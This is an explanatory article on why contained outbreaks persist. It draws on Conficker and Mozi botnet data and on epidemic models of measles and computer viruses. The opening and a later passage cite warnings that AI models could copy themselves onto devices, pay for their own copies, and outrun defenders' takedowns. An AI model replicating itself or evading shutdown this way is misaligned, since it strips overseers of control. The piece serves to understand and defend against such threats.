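# Why contained outbreaks persist: Conficker, botnets, endemic disease and rogue AI populations

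## What does it mean to contain an outbreak without ending it?

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Conficker, a program that copies itself between Windows computers, was contained but not eradicated. In 2009, a few months after it appeared, a coalition of companies and researchers cut most of the infected machines off from the people who had written it, and those people later abandoned it. Six years later, nearly a million machines still carried it, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). It was still spreading through old industrial networks in July 2026, according to *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), a guide by Carhart and Hoff, who respond to such infections for the security company Dragos.

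Conficker's opponents contained the outbreak, meaning they prevented the worst harm it could have caused without removing every infection. The same can happen with any replicator, which is anything that copies itself using the resources of a host. The host is a person for the smallpox virus and a computer for Conficker. An AI system that installs itself on new machines would also be a replicator, and its host might be a computer or a paid account with a company that runs AI models.

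People now ask whether AI systems could persist in this way because the AI company Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small, freely available models may be months away from spreading across household devices on their own (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Some models could already complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). The company expects that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

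### Worms, botnets and takedowns

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Conficker first spread by scanning the internet for Windows machines that lacked a particular security update. Many worms also let an operator control the machines they infect. Together these machines form a botnet, which the operator can use to distribute more malicious software, flood websites with traffic or hide the source of other criminal traffic.

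Defenders usually attack the link between the infected machines and their operator. An infected machine has to get its instructions from somewhere, often a web address that the malicious program contains or calculates. If defenders get control of that address, they can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. The infected machines then contact the sinkhole instead of the operator, who loses control of them, and the defenders get a log of every machine that tried to connect.

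Such logs are the main evidence on how fast Conficker declined. They record internet addresses, and a home connection in Germany typically got a new address every 24 hours, so a single infected computer could appear as seven different addresses in a week. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses hour by hour. Hourly counts miss machines that are switched off, but they allow a fair comparison of trends between countries.

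A takedown cuts a botnet off from its operator, either by sinkhole or by seizing the operator's servers, but usually leaves the machines infected. Remediation removes the infection from each machine and closes the hole it came through. *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, shows how much work this involves. Its steps are to disconnect the machine, restart it in safe mode, scan it, change every password, reinstall the operating system if doubts remain, and keep the software up to date.

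Containing an outbreak and cleaning it up fall to different people. In November 2026 police forces seized 235 servers and 257 web domains in one round of an international operation against cybercrime services. Shadowserver, an organisation that supplies defenders with data on infections, then sent out a special report so that others could notify the victims and deal with their stolen passwords, according to its *News & Insights*. A few agencies can plan a seizure together, but cleanup depends on thousands or millions of owners, many of whom don't know that anything is wrong. The coalition that fought Conficker named cleanup as its top failure as early as 2010.

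### The reproduction number

Whether an outbreak grows or shrinks depends on how many new infections each infection causes. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average when every host is susceptible. R is the average under current conditions, with some hosts immune or otherwise protected. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, an overview of the last stages of disease elimination, give the simplest relation between them:

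R = R0 × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the population that control measures protect. For a worm, p might be the share of computers that have the security update.

An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose R0 is 4. If a vaccine protects half the population, R is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and 100 infections lead to 200, then 400. If it protects 80%, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and 100 infections lead to 80, then 64, and about 11 after ten rounds.

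R doesn't measure time, however, and a round of infection may take a week or several years. R is the rate at which each infection produces new ones, divided by the rate at which infections end. If both rates halve, R stays the same, but the outbreak takes twice as long to fade. A forgotten computer can stay infected for ten years with an R of zero if it infects no others.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pay for and copy themselves, compares the same two rates. According to the paper, persistence becomes practical for these agents once new copies start up faster than defenders take old ones down, which means R exceeds 1.

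### From control to extinction

Some writers once used "eradication" to mean that a germ no longer existed anywhere, while others meant only that it had stopped spreading in one area. In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of eradication, settled on a scale of five outcomes, which Dowdle sets out in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. The outcomes differ in how much the disease declines, over what area, whether the illness or the infection itself disappears, and whether interventions must continue.

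| Rung | What defenders have achieved | What they must keep doing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Illness, infection or death down to a locally acceptable level | Continue the measures that hold the level down | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the illness in a defined area | Continue the measures that prevent the illness | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with the agent in a defined area | Prevent transmission from starting again | Measles, polio |
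| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | Nothing: control measures can stop | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Nothing: no stock is left to guard | None |

Containment corresponds to control, which is a level below eradication. Reaching eradication matters most to funders, because anything short of it commits defenders to an effort with no end date.

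Neonatal tetanus shows why it is useful to distinguish disease from infection. The bacterium lives in soil, so it remains there even if a country protects every newborn. Similarly, a successful botnet takedown stops the crimes but leaves the machines infected. The comparison holds only partly, because an infected machine is still compromised when no one controls the worm. Conficker turns off Windows updates and popular antivirus products, which leaves the machine open to other attackers.

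Elimination, without further qualification, usually means the elimination of infections, where transmission has ended in one region but continues elsewhere. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the term in malaria control, quotes a definition from a 1982 international conference that calls this outcome "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". For example, vaccination rid western Europe's foxes of rabies, but Klepac and colleagues note that the region still needs a protective belt against infection from neighbouring areas.

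A working group at a later conference found the word "elimination" so confusing that it suggested dropping it and speaking of degrees of control leading to eradication. The CDC, the US public health agency, published the group's conclusions. The group's definition of eradication applied to "a defined geographical area", so a country could have eradicated a disease that was still common next door. The Dahlem terms distinguish regional from worldwide success, which seems more useful for anything that travels as easily as a virus or a worm.

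Smallpox has been eradicated, but the virus is not extinct. Live Science's *Smallpox* notes that two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are still allowed to keep it. Medical Xpress (2020) recounts the death of a British medical photographer who worked near a smallpox laboratory and caught the disease a year after the last natural case. So although mass vaccination could stop, someone still has to guard the remaining stocks.

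Extinction is hardly a realistic aim for malicious software, because researchers keep samples to study, and a stored sample can be an exact working copy.

### Residual persistence, endemic persistence and reseeding

Below eradication, a replicator can survive in three ways. They can look much the same from a distance, and they call for different remedies.

In residual persistence, an outbreak survives because old infections disappear very slowly, even though few or no new ones occur. Conficker on home and office computers is the standard example. In the median country of the 62 that Asghari and colleagues compared, the number of infections fell by 37% a year after its peak. At that rate, a million infections would take about thirty years to dwindle to one. Defenders can recognize residual persistence by the age of the infections, since most are old and new ones are rare. They can wait for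 the remaining infections to disappear or speed up their removal.

An endemic outbreak persists because new infections keep replacing those that end. Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, persists this way. In late 2023 someone, perhaps its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that replaced the malware on infected devices and shut it down. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) tracked the botnet for ten months in 2025 and still counted about 12,500 infected devices on an average day. It found no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, so probably nobody was running the botnet.

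The typical Mozi infection is nevertheless very young. Each infection gets an identifier when it starts, which let the researchers measure a median duration of about ten hours. Without new infections, the population would shrink to a small remnant within weeks. The count held steady, so the malware must have been infecting devices continually, probably thousands a day. Some of these may have been the same devices, since a reinfected device gets a new identifier. The signs of endemic persistence are therefore young infections and a steady supply of new ones from within the population. Cleaning individual devices achieves little here unless it also brings R below 1, because a cleaned device that still has the same vulnerability can be infected again.

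Reseeding is the return of a replicator from outside the cleaned population. It may come from a stored copy, as in the photographer's case, from a person who releases it again, or from a reservoir, a place where it survives beyond the reach of control measures. Carhart and Hoff describe an everyday example in which a maintenance contractor plugs a programming device into a plant that has just removed Conficker and reinfects it. Investigators can recognize reseeding by tracing new infections to a source outside the cleaned population, typically after a period with none. The remedy is to tighten the controls on what enters. If one contractor's device got past the screening, Carhart and Hoff advise fixing the screening rather than repeating the whole cleanup.

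What counts as "outside" depends on the population being considered. A traveller who brings measles into a country that had eliminated it has reseeded that country, but not the world as a whole, because measles never went away globally. The boundary can also fall within a single building. Operators of industrial plants sometimes leave an infected machine alone because cleaning it might halt production, and that machine can then be a reservoir for the machines around it.

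A count of infections over time is often not enough to identify the kind of persistence. A decline of 37% a year could mean that infections last for years and hardly spread, or that owners clean their machines quickly and the worm reinfects almost as many. When Asghari and colleagues tried to fit standard epidemic models to the Conficker data, they found that for some countries different combinations of spreading and recovery rates matched the curve equally well. They settled for describing the decline without modelling its causes.

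Conficker's persistence seems mainly residual. The worm's makers had left, and in many countries the infections disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows they lived on, which suggests neglected machines. But two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers caught Conficker again soon after cleaning it off, so some machines were being reinfected even as the total fell. In the factories and plants where Carhart and Hoff work, machines can go without the security update for decades and the worm keeps moving between them, so its persistence there may well be more endemic than residual, though on a small scale.

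## What decides whether a replicator dies out or settles in?

R falls as an outbreak grows, because each infected host leaves one fewer to infect, so no outbreak can keep R above 1 forever. The infection becomes endemic if it settles at the level where R is 1, meaning that each infection causes one new infection on average. What happens to hosts after they recover mostly determines how high that level is and whether chance could end the infection there.

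### Hosts that can catch it again

In the simplest model, which epidemiologists call SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible), a host that recovers is immediately susceptible again. This model fits a computer whose owner removes a worm but doesn't install the update that would keep it out.

Suppose a share y of all hosts is infected. Only 1 − y of an infected host's contacts are then susceptible, so R = R0 × (1 − y). Setting R to 1 gives the steady infected share:

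y = 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 1.5, a third of the hosts are infected at any time, and with an R0 of 5 the share is 80%. Clancy and Tjia (2017), in *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models*, write the same model as a rate of change:

dy/dt = βy(1 − y) − γy

Here β is the rate at which an infected host would infect others if all of them were susceptible, γ is the recovery rate, and R0 is β/γ. If R0 is above 1, the infected share moves towards 1 − 1/R0 from any starting point above zero. A one-off cleanup therefore has no lasting effect unless it removes every infection or changes one of the two rates.

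Something like this happened in March 1992, when news reports warned that a computer virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on the 6th. People queued to buy anti-virus software, and many checked their machines within a few days. They found viruses of all kinds, including about three times as many cases of one called Stoned as of Michelangelo, according to White, Kephart and Chess's review of their research at IBM, *Computer Viruses* (1995). Reports of viruses fell for a few months and then rose again.

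### Hosts that become immune

People who recover from measles are immune for life, so the virus depends on a supply of people who have never had it, mostly young children. The SIR model (susceptible-infected-recovered) describes such infections, and the version that matters for persistence includes births and deaths. Nåsell (1999), in *On the time to extinction in recurrent epidemics*, gives the steady state, which amounts to:

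infected share = μ/(γ + μ) × (1 − 1/R0)

The recovery rate is again γ, and the birth and death rates both equal μ, so the population size stays constant. The fraction μ/(γ + μ) is the average length of an infection divided by the average host lifespan, so very few hosts are infected at once when infections are short and hosts live long.

A city of 300,000 people who live for 70 years has about 12 births a day. If measles has an R0 of 15, then in the steady state 14 out of 15 children eventually catch it, which makes about 11 new cases a day. Each case is infectious for 8 days, so about 88 people are infected on average. In the SIS model, the same R0 would give 280,000 infected people.

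Immunity also protects people who don't have it. If enough hosts are immune, R stays below 1 and outbreaks can't grow, which is what herd immunity means.

### How chance ends an outbreak

These equations treat the number of infected hosts as a smooth quantity, but it is a whole number that rises and falls by chance. If the last few infected hosts all recover before they infect others, the outbreak ends, even if R is above 1.

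A replicator's risk of dying out is high at the very start. In a population without immunity, a single case sets off an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R0, a standard result that *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* restates. With an R0 of 1.5, two out of three introductions die out. Repeated introductions soon make an epidemic likely, though, and ten in a row would all die out less than 2% of the time.

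An established infection's risk of dying out depends on how much the number of infected people fluctuates. For the city of 300,000, Nåsell's approximation gives a standard deviation of about 137 around an average of 88 infected people, so the number could easily fall to zero. Nåsell also cites a calculation that puts the standard deviation at 57% of the average even in a city of a million. Real fluctuations are partly seasonal. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007) describes how school terms bring children together and help to drive large epidemics, followed by deep troughs in which the virus can disappear from a town.

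The statistician Maurice Bartlett studied this pattern in measles records in the 1950s. Large cities always had cases, but in smaller ones the disease repeatedly died out and returned only when someone brought it back. Bartlett counted a "fade-out" whenever three or more weeks passed without a new reported case. The critical community size is the population above which fade-outs stop. Conlan and Grenfell put it at 250,000 to 500,000 people for measles, based on the work of Bartlett and others, while *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*, a review of research on disease and city size, gives Bartlett's own figure as 300,000 to 400,000.

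Models in the mid-1990s still could not explain that figure. Measles died out much too easily in them, so they overestimated the critical community size, as Keeling and Grenfell (1997) pointed out in *Disease extinction and community size*. Simple models give patients the same chance of recovering every day, however long they have been ill. Keeling and Grenfell used a more realistic distribution of infection lengths and came much closer to the real threshold.

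Nåsell defines the critical community size as the population in which the expected time to extinction reaches a chosen value, so the size varies with that choice and is not a sharp threshold. In simulations with values close to polio's and an assumed lifespan of 50 years, the infection lasted about 6 years on average among 20,000 people, 34 years among 50,000 and 285 years among 100,000.

### From a hundred hosts to a thousand

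Without immunity, a far smaller population is enough. Andersson and Djehiche published an approximation in 1998 for the average time T that an SIS infection lasts once it has settled at its steady level. Clancy and Tjia give it as:

T ≈ (1/γ) × √(2π/N) × R0/(R0 − 1)² × e^(N(ln R0 − 1 + 1/R0))

N is the number of hosts and 1/γ is the recovery period, the average time a host stays infected. Because N is in the exponent, doubling the number of hosts roughly squares the survival time. With an R0 of 1.5, the formula gives these values:

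| Hosts | Average time to extinction, in recovery periods | If a recovery period is one week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 2,000 | About 39 years |
| 200 | About 2 million | About 38,000 years |
| 1,000 | About 10³¹ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

Clancy and Tjia compared the formula with exact calculations and found that it correctly describes how survival time grows with the population. Luczak notes in *Extinction times in the stochastic logistic epidemic* that the infection always dies out eventually. But with a thousand hosts at this R0, it would survive so long that it would be permanent for all practical purposes.

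R0 matters as much as population size. At an R0 of 1.1, an infection lasts only about 700 recovery periods in a population of 1,000 hosts, less time than it lasts in a population of 100 at an R0 of 1.5. Defenders who can't get R0 below 1 may still gain a lot by getting it close to 1, at least if the population is small.

Once an infection has settled in, its chance of dying out in the coming year is the same whether it has been around for one year or fifty. A worm that has circulated at a steady level for two decades is no closer to dying out than when it first settled, unless something about its hosts or its removal has changed.

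Below the threshold, population size has little effect on how long an outbreak lasts. With an R0 of 0.8, an outbreak that starts from one host ends after about two recovery periods on average, however many other hosts there are. If it starts with a fixed share of the population infected, it lasts only about 12 recovery periods longer in a population ten times as large. But recovery periods can be long. If computers stay infected for five years on average, 12 periods are 60 years, and owners and defenders would hardly distinguish the remaining infections from permanent ones.

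### A supply of new hosts

An infection that confers immunity needs new hosts to persist, and their absolute number matters most. *Think globally, act locally*, a comparison of measles across countries, looked at how often a country had a month with fewer than ten reported cases. The number of unvaccinated births predicted this much better than the percentage of children vaccinated. A large country can vaccinate a higher percentage of its children than a small one and still leave more of them susceptible. A country that has 10 million births a year and vaccinates 95% of the children leaves 500,000 susceptible each year, while one that has 200,000 births and vaccinates 70% leaves only 60,000.

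Vaccination reduces the supply of susceptible people, as a lower birth rate would. In England and Wales, it raised the critical community size for whooping cough from 150,000–250,000 people to 800,000–1,000,000, according to *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures*.

More births don't always help the virus persist, because a replicator that spreads too fast can run out of hosts and die out. In Conlan and Grenfell's simulations of measles, raising the birth rate from 20 to 40 per thousand people a year sharply reduced the critical community size, but raising it only to 30 increased it. At 30, the extra children fed a bigger epidemic every second year, which left so few susceptible hosts that cases fell lower afterwards.

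For computer viruses, the supply depends on what machines people buy. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, spread only through disks in a computer's first floppy drive, and it started out on 5.25-inch disks. As computers with 3.5-inch drives replaced the older ones, Stoned had fewer machines to infect and declined. White and colleagues, who made anti-virus software, concluded that changes like this had affected which viruses rose and fell worldwide more than anti-virus software had. If the software had caused the declines, all the common viruses should have declined, since even old anti-virus programs could detect them, but several were increasing.

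### Patches that reinfect one another

Few populations mix evenly. People live in towns and computers sit in company networks, and an infection that dies out in one town or network can return from another. Suppose each of ten towns is free of a disease 10% of the time. If their epidemics rise and fall together, all ten are free of it at once 10% of the time, and the disease may well vanish. If their epidemics are independent, all ten are free of it at once only one time in ten billion.

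Measles in England and Wales behaved somewhat like the independent towns once vaccination began. Moderate vaccination didn't change the critical community size much, which Conlan and Grenfell attribute partly to epidemics in different places becoming less synchronized.

Separate patches of hosts help an infection persist only if it spreads between them often enough. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* estimates that the virus needs between 10,000 and 70,000 camels to persist, far more than any reported herd contains, so it must depend on contact between herds. In that model, the virus needed more camels when they lived in weakly connected groups than when they all mixed freely. Persistence seems to be easiest with an intermediate amount of contact, enough to reintroduce the infection where it has died out but not so much that outbreaks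 rise and fall together in every patch.

Companies in the early 1990s were patches too. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (Kephart and White, 1992) covers every virus incident recorded in a large group of well-run organisations, counting all the infections that followed from one arrival as a single incident. When the organisations were first introducing anti-virus measures, such as central reporting, the average incident infected 3.4 computers. In 1991, with the measures in place, the average was 1.6, and 80% of incidents were confined to one machine. Uncommon viruses rarely turned up twice in the same place or at around the same time, which suggests that they were not spreading internally.

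Kephart and White concluded that these organisations were below the epidemic threshold and couldn't sustain a virus by themselves, while many viruses were above it in the world at large. Each company kept eliminating its viruses, but new infections kept arriving from outside. A security manager who saw viruses there year after year might have mistakenly thought they were endemic to the company.

### Why early computer viruses stayed rare

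Kephart and White began applying disease models to computer viruses in 1991. They wanted to explain why the epidemics many people had predicted hadn't happened. Most viruses never spread, and by 1995 fewer than 10% of the thousands known had turned up in a real incident. Those that did spread took months or years to become common, then levelled off with only a small percentage of computers infected.

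The epidemic threshold explains many of the failures, since a virus dies out if people find and remove it faster than it spreads. To explain the slow growth of the others, Kephart and White looked at how people shared software. If people mostly swap disks within a small circle, a virus soon reaches machines that already have it, and its growth can be roughly linear instead of exponential.

*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) proposes a "kill signal" as an explanation for the low plateau in well-protected businesses. When someone finds an infected machine, defenders also check the machines it has been in contact with, which raises the removal rate where the virus is most likely to be. This explanation is less convincing for the rest of the world, where most people had no one to exchange such signals with.

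### Highly connected hosts

The low plateau is hard to explain with the SIS model, in which 1% of computers stay infected only if R0 is about 1.01. One virus might happen to have that value, but it is unlikely that all the successful ones do. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, took this as a sign that the model used the wrong kind of network.

They first measured how long computer viruses last, using four years of reports on 814 of them. Many disappeared within two months. After that the decline was steady, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for some types and six to nine months for others. Viruses lasted this long even though anti-virus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. The true lifetimes may be longer, because the study counted only viruses that appeared and vanished within the four years, which left out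 the longest-lived ones.

Then they ran the SIS model on a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links but a small number, the hubs, have enormously many. The internet has roughly this structure. They described each virus by its spreading rate λ, the rate at which it crosses a single link divided by the rate at which machines recover. If every machine had exactly six links and λ were 0.05, each infection would cause at most 0.3 new ones and the virus would die out. In a scale-free network with an average of six links, the infected share is instead approximately:

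infected share ≈ 2e^(−1/(3λ))

This gives about 0.25% of machines for a λ of 0.05 and about 7% for a λ of 0.1. The share gets very small as λ falls but never reaches zero, so there is no epidemic threshold. A virus can therefore survive at a low level without a finely tuned R0. Hubs make this possible because they are easy to infect and can infect many others before anyone cleans them.

The threshold vanishes completely only in an infinite network. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, by Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, proves results for finite networks, where every infection eventually dies out and the question is how quickly. One case is a single hub with n neighbours, where the hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting each other. The boundary between a quick end and a very long survival lies at a λ of around 1/√n, or about 0.01 for a hub with 10,000 neighbours.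 The boundary drops to zero in an infinite scale-free network because there is always a bigger hub, but a real network has a biggest hub, so its boundary is low but above zero.

This correction may not change much for a network as large as the internet. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of up to 8.5 million nodes and found that the share of infected nodes didn't depend on network size at the spreading rates they tried. Defenders can target the hubs, however. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, describes a growing scale-free network in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to stop a virus.

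A more damaging objection is that the model lets a cured machine catch the virus again and go on spreading it. Lloyd, who had worked on the same problem with May, pointed this out in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. A hub that gets a permanent fix after its first infection can't catch the virus again or keep spreading it. The vanishing threshold therefore applies best to machines that owners clean without closing the security hole, and much less to machines with the update that fixes it.

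### What the models leave out

Most work comparing malware with germs has relied on theory and simulation, as Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin observe in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*. The comparison can hold up poorly when tested against real data, as Asghari and colleagues found with Conficker.

The removal rate is constant in the basic models, but in practice it can change a great deal. Jerusalem, a virus that infected program files, was among the most common in 1990 and had almost disappeared by 1995. White and colleagues traced its decline to the popularity of Windows, which often failed to start on a machine with this type of virus. Users then had to repair or reinstall the system, which removed the virus whether or not they knew about it. The rate can also fall, because careful owners clean their machines early and the remaining infections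 are increasingly on machines that nobody looks after.

Defenders also adjust their efforts to the number of infections. When only a few are left, they may trace and remove each one, or they may decide that the problem is over and stop looking. This choice matters most when numbers are low, because chance then has the greatest effect on whether the outbreak survives. A model with a fixed removal rate can't represent either decision.

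Human operators are harder still to include. The extinction-time formula assumes that an outbreak can't restart once it reaches zero infections. Conlan and Grenfell allow for reseeding by adding a small, constant number of infected people from outside. This is reasonable for travellers with measles, but an operator with a stored copy of a worm can wait until defenders have lost interest, rewrite the program to get around whatever stopped it, and release it on thousands of machines at once. The worm then avoids the risky early stage in which most introductions fail.

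## Why is Conficker still on machines its makers abandoned?

Conficker's makers last used it in April 2009, as far as anyone knows. Since then its numbers have depended on how well it spreads unaided and how quickly people remove it. Asghari and colleagues chose it because this makes it a better test of cleanup than most malware. Attackers and defenders usually react to each other, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a rise or fall in infections.

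### How the worm spread

On 23 October 2008, four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a security update that blocks the worm's original method of attack. The update fixed a flaw that let an attacker run a program on someone else's Windows computer over a network without logging in, and Microsoft thought the flaw serious enough to release the update outside its monthly schedule. But many people don't install updates promptly. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked this one in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the response that draws on interviews with 15 participants.

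The research institute SRI International was monitoring a range of internet addresses when the worm came out. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break in, only slightly more than the usual traffic from older malware. The number began to rise at 6 pm, and by 9 the next morning it had reached 115,000 an hour.

According to CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic, an infected machine scanned its own local network, addresses near machines it had already infected, and random addresses across the internet. The local scanning helped the worm spread quickly through companies that had many networked computers and were slow to update them.

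A second version, released on 29 December, added two methods that didn't rely on the flaw, so it could infect even computers with the October update. It guessed weak passwords on shared network folders, such as "password" or "123456", and it copied itself onto USB sticks. Many people saved their files to a stick, removed the worm from the computer, then reinfected it by plugging the stick back in. The British, French and German armed forces all had infections in early 2009, and Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of material on the response, mentions more than 800 infected computers in Sheffield's hospitals.

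### The contest over domain names

If a worm contacts its makers at a fixed web address, defenders can seize the address. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them all. Its makers could calculate the same list, register any one of the names and leave instructions there, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. Defenders also couldn't use a captured domain to make the worm delete itself, because encryption prevented anyone but the makers from giving it commands.

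Researchers soon worked out the calculation from the worm's code and could then list the domains in advance. Some began registering them one at a time at their own expense. In early February 2009 this became an organised effort, the Conficker Working Group, whose members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the companies that run domain endings such as .com, and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. ICANN agreed to waive its registration fees, which mattered because a similar effort against a spam botnet a few months earlier had collapsed after about two weeks for lack of money. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

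The makers responded with version C, which generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, mostly national ones. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help before the new list took effect on 1 April. Most cooperated, and the day passed without incident despite alarming press coverage.

Each version C machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains, so a single missed domain would have reached about 1% of those machines that day. With the earlier versions, it could have reached nearly all the machines running them. This may be one reason many in the group thought the earlier versions mattered more.

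On 10 and 17 March the group missed domains it should have registered, and the makers moved more machines to version C, which eventually reached nearly a million. Version C machines could also pass updates directly to one another without using a domain. In April the makers used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for the fake software, according to Asghari and colleagues. The additions deleted themselves on 3 May, and the makers seem to have sent nothing since. Some participants wondered whether the publicity had scared them off.

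The group had to keep blocking domains indefinitely because every infected machine kept calculating new ones. If the group had stopped, the makers could have regained control of millions of computers. Some national registries later stopped blocking version C's domains, and participants described burnout. When The Rendon Group asked participants what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort.

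### Why so few people cleaned up

The group thought its biggest success was keeping the makers from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. At least five million were still infected when The Rendon Group interviewed the working group's members. Those who had seen cleanup as a goal used phrases like "absolute failure" and "barely even touched", though one thought the group should never have attempted something impossible.

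Cleanup hadn't been a central aim at the start. One participant recalled that in February 2009 the group thought it could "patch our way out of the problem", meaning it only had to hold the makers off until Microsoft and the antivirus companies got their tools to customers. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January, but it reached people mainly through automatic updates, which Conficker turned off. Conficker also blocked access to security companies' websites. People who had never installed the October update were unlikely to get the removal tool either.

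Most owners had little reason to look for the worm. It used too little of a computer's capacity to slow it noticeably, and once defenders controlled the domains, the worm did almost nothing except try to spread and contact its makers. Internet providers could find out which customers had it, but contacting them cost money. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers thought a neutralised botnet posed too small a risk to justify the expense.

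The risk was larger than it looked, because a computer with an old worm is often vulnerable to newer ones. In late 2014 the researchers compared six weeks of Conficker's sinkhole logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Of the 1.9 million addresses in the GameOver Zeus logs, about 284,000, or 15%, also appeared in Conficker's. Some of the overlap may come from providers sharing and reassigning addresses, and a day-by-day comparison found only 6%. Even that is high, since independent lists of malicious addresses typically overlap by less than 1%.

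### What the sinkhole logs show

Asghari and colleagues used logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries, mostly members of the OECD or the European Union and others with many infections. They left out India, where groups of customers appeared to share IP addresses, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps lasting months.

The hourly counts described earlier dealt with changing addresses. Sinkhole failures were a separate problem. When a server goes down for a week, infections seem to vanish and then come back. The researchers compared each weekly count with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. To compare large and small countries, they divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers.

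The curves had a similar shape everywhere, with a fast rise, a plateau and a long decline. The researchers described them with two equations, one for each side of the peak:

before the peak: infections = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: infections = H × e^(−d(t − t_P))

The first is logistic growth, which starts out exponential and slows as it approaches a ceiling K. Here r is the growth rate and t₀ is the time when infections reach half of K. The second is exponential decay from a peak of height H at time t_P, where d is the weekly rate of decline. Together the equations account for at least 95% of the variation over time in every country.

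At the peak, the hourly count ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others. Most countries peaked around the end of 2010. By then the security update was two years old, and the first arrests, of people connected with the fake antivirus software, came only in mid-2011, so neither explains the timing. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, which fits the finding that countries where it had grown faster tended to peak earlier.

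After the peak, infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. A publicity campaign or new tool that cleaned many machines at once would have caused a sudden drop, but almost no country's curve shows one. The exception is China, where the count dropped sharply in late 2010, perhaps because users moved to a newer type of internet address that the sinkhole couldn't detect. Owners elsewhere appear to have removed or replaced infected machines one at a time, for their own reasons.

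The median rate of decline was 0.009 a week, or 37% a year. In the slowest countries it was about 0.005 a week, or 23% a year, and in the fastest the number of infected machines fell by more than half each year. A high peak didn't imply slow cleanup, since Belarus had the fastest decline despite a peak well above the median.

### Whether organised cleanup made a difference

Several governments and industries tried to get infected computers cleaned, which the Working Group hadn't done. By late 2011 Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes against botnets. Germany's programme collected data on infected computers, notified the owners through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre.

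Asghari and colleagues found no sign that such programmes sped up the removal of Conficker. The rate of decline did not differ significantly between countries with and without one (p = 0.54). If the programmes had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about half the time.

The programmes worked mainly through consumer internet providers, whose networks held 89% of Germany's infections in 2010 and well over half in the other countries with programmes. This counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that the programmes were aimed at the wrong networks. German and Dutch participants said their programmes had passed Conficker data on to providers, but the providers probably did little with it.

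This is weaker evidence against cleanup programmes in general than it might appear. With so few countries in one group, the test could easily miss a modest effect. Staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010, so a comparison of later decline rates would not include that work. In the Netherlands, the share of infections on consumer providers' networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so those networks got rid of the worm faster than the rest of the country. Two North American providers that notified customers on their own initiative also had comparatively low peaks, although some customers ignored every notice.

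Finland is the most encouraging case. Its national computer emergency team, telecoms regulator and main internet providers have run a joint notification and cleanup system since 2005, three years before Conficker, and the country has had low infection rates for years. Asghari and colleagues credit this sustained effort for the low rates. But they don't isolate its effect from Finland's other advantages, such as its advanced digital development and low software piracy, both of which are associated with low infection rates elsewhere.

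Software piracy and ICT development together explained 78% of the variation between countries in the height of the peak. This was after adjusting for how many people in each country used Windows XP or Vista, the main versions the worm could infect. The index of ICT development measures a country's digital infrastructure, use and skills. At the same level of ICT development, a country with a high piracy rate had a peak 5.5 times that of a country with a low one. Low ICT development went with a peak 2.2 times as high when piracy was held equal.

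Piracy could contribute directly, because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy. They then miss both the security fix and the removal tool. Microsoft has said that it provides security updates to unlicensed copies too, but users may not know this or trust it. A correlation between countries can't prove that this is the cause, since piracy is also correlated with many other things. Still, it supports the researchers' advice to install security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not.

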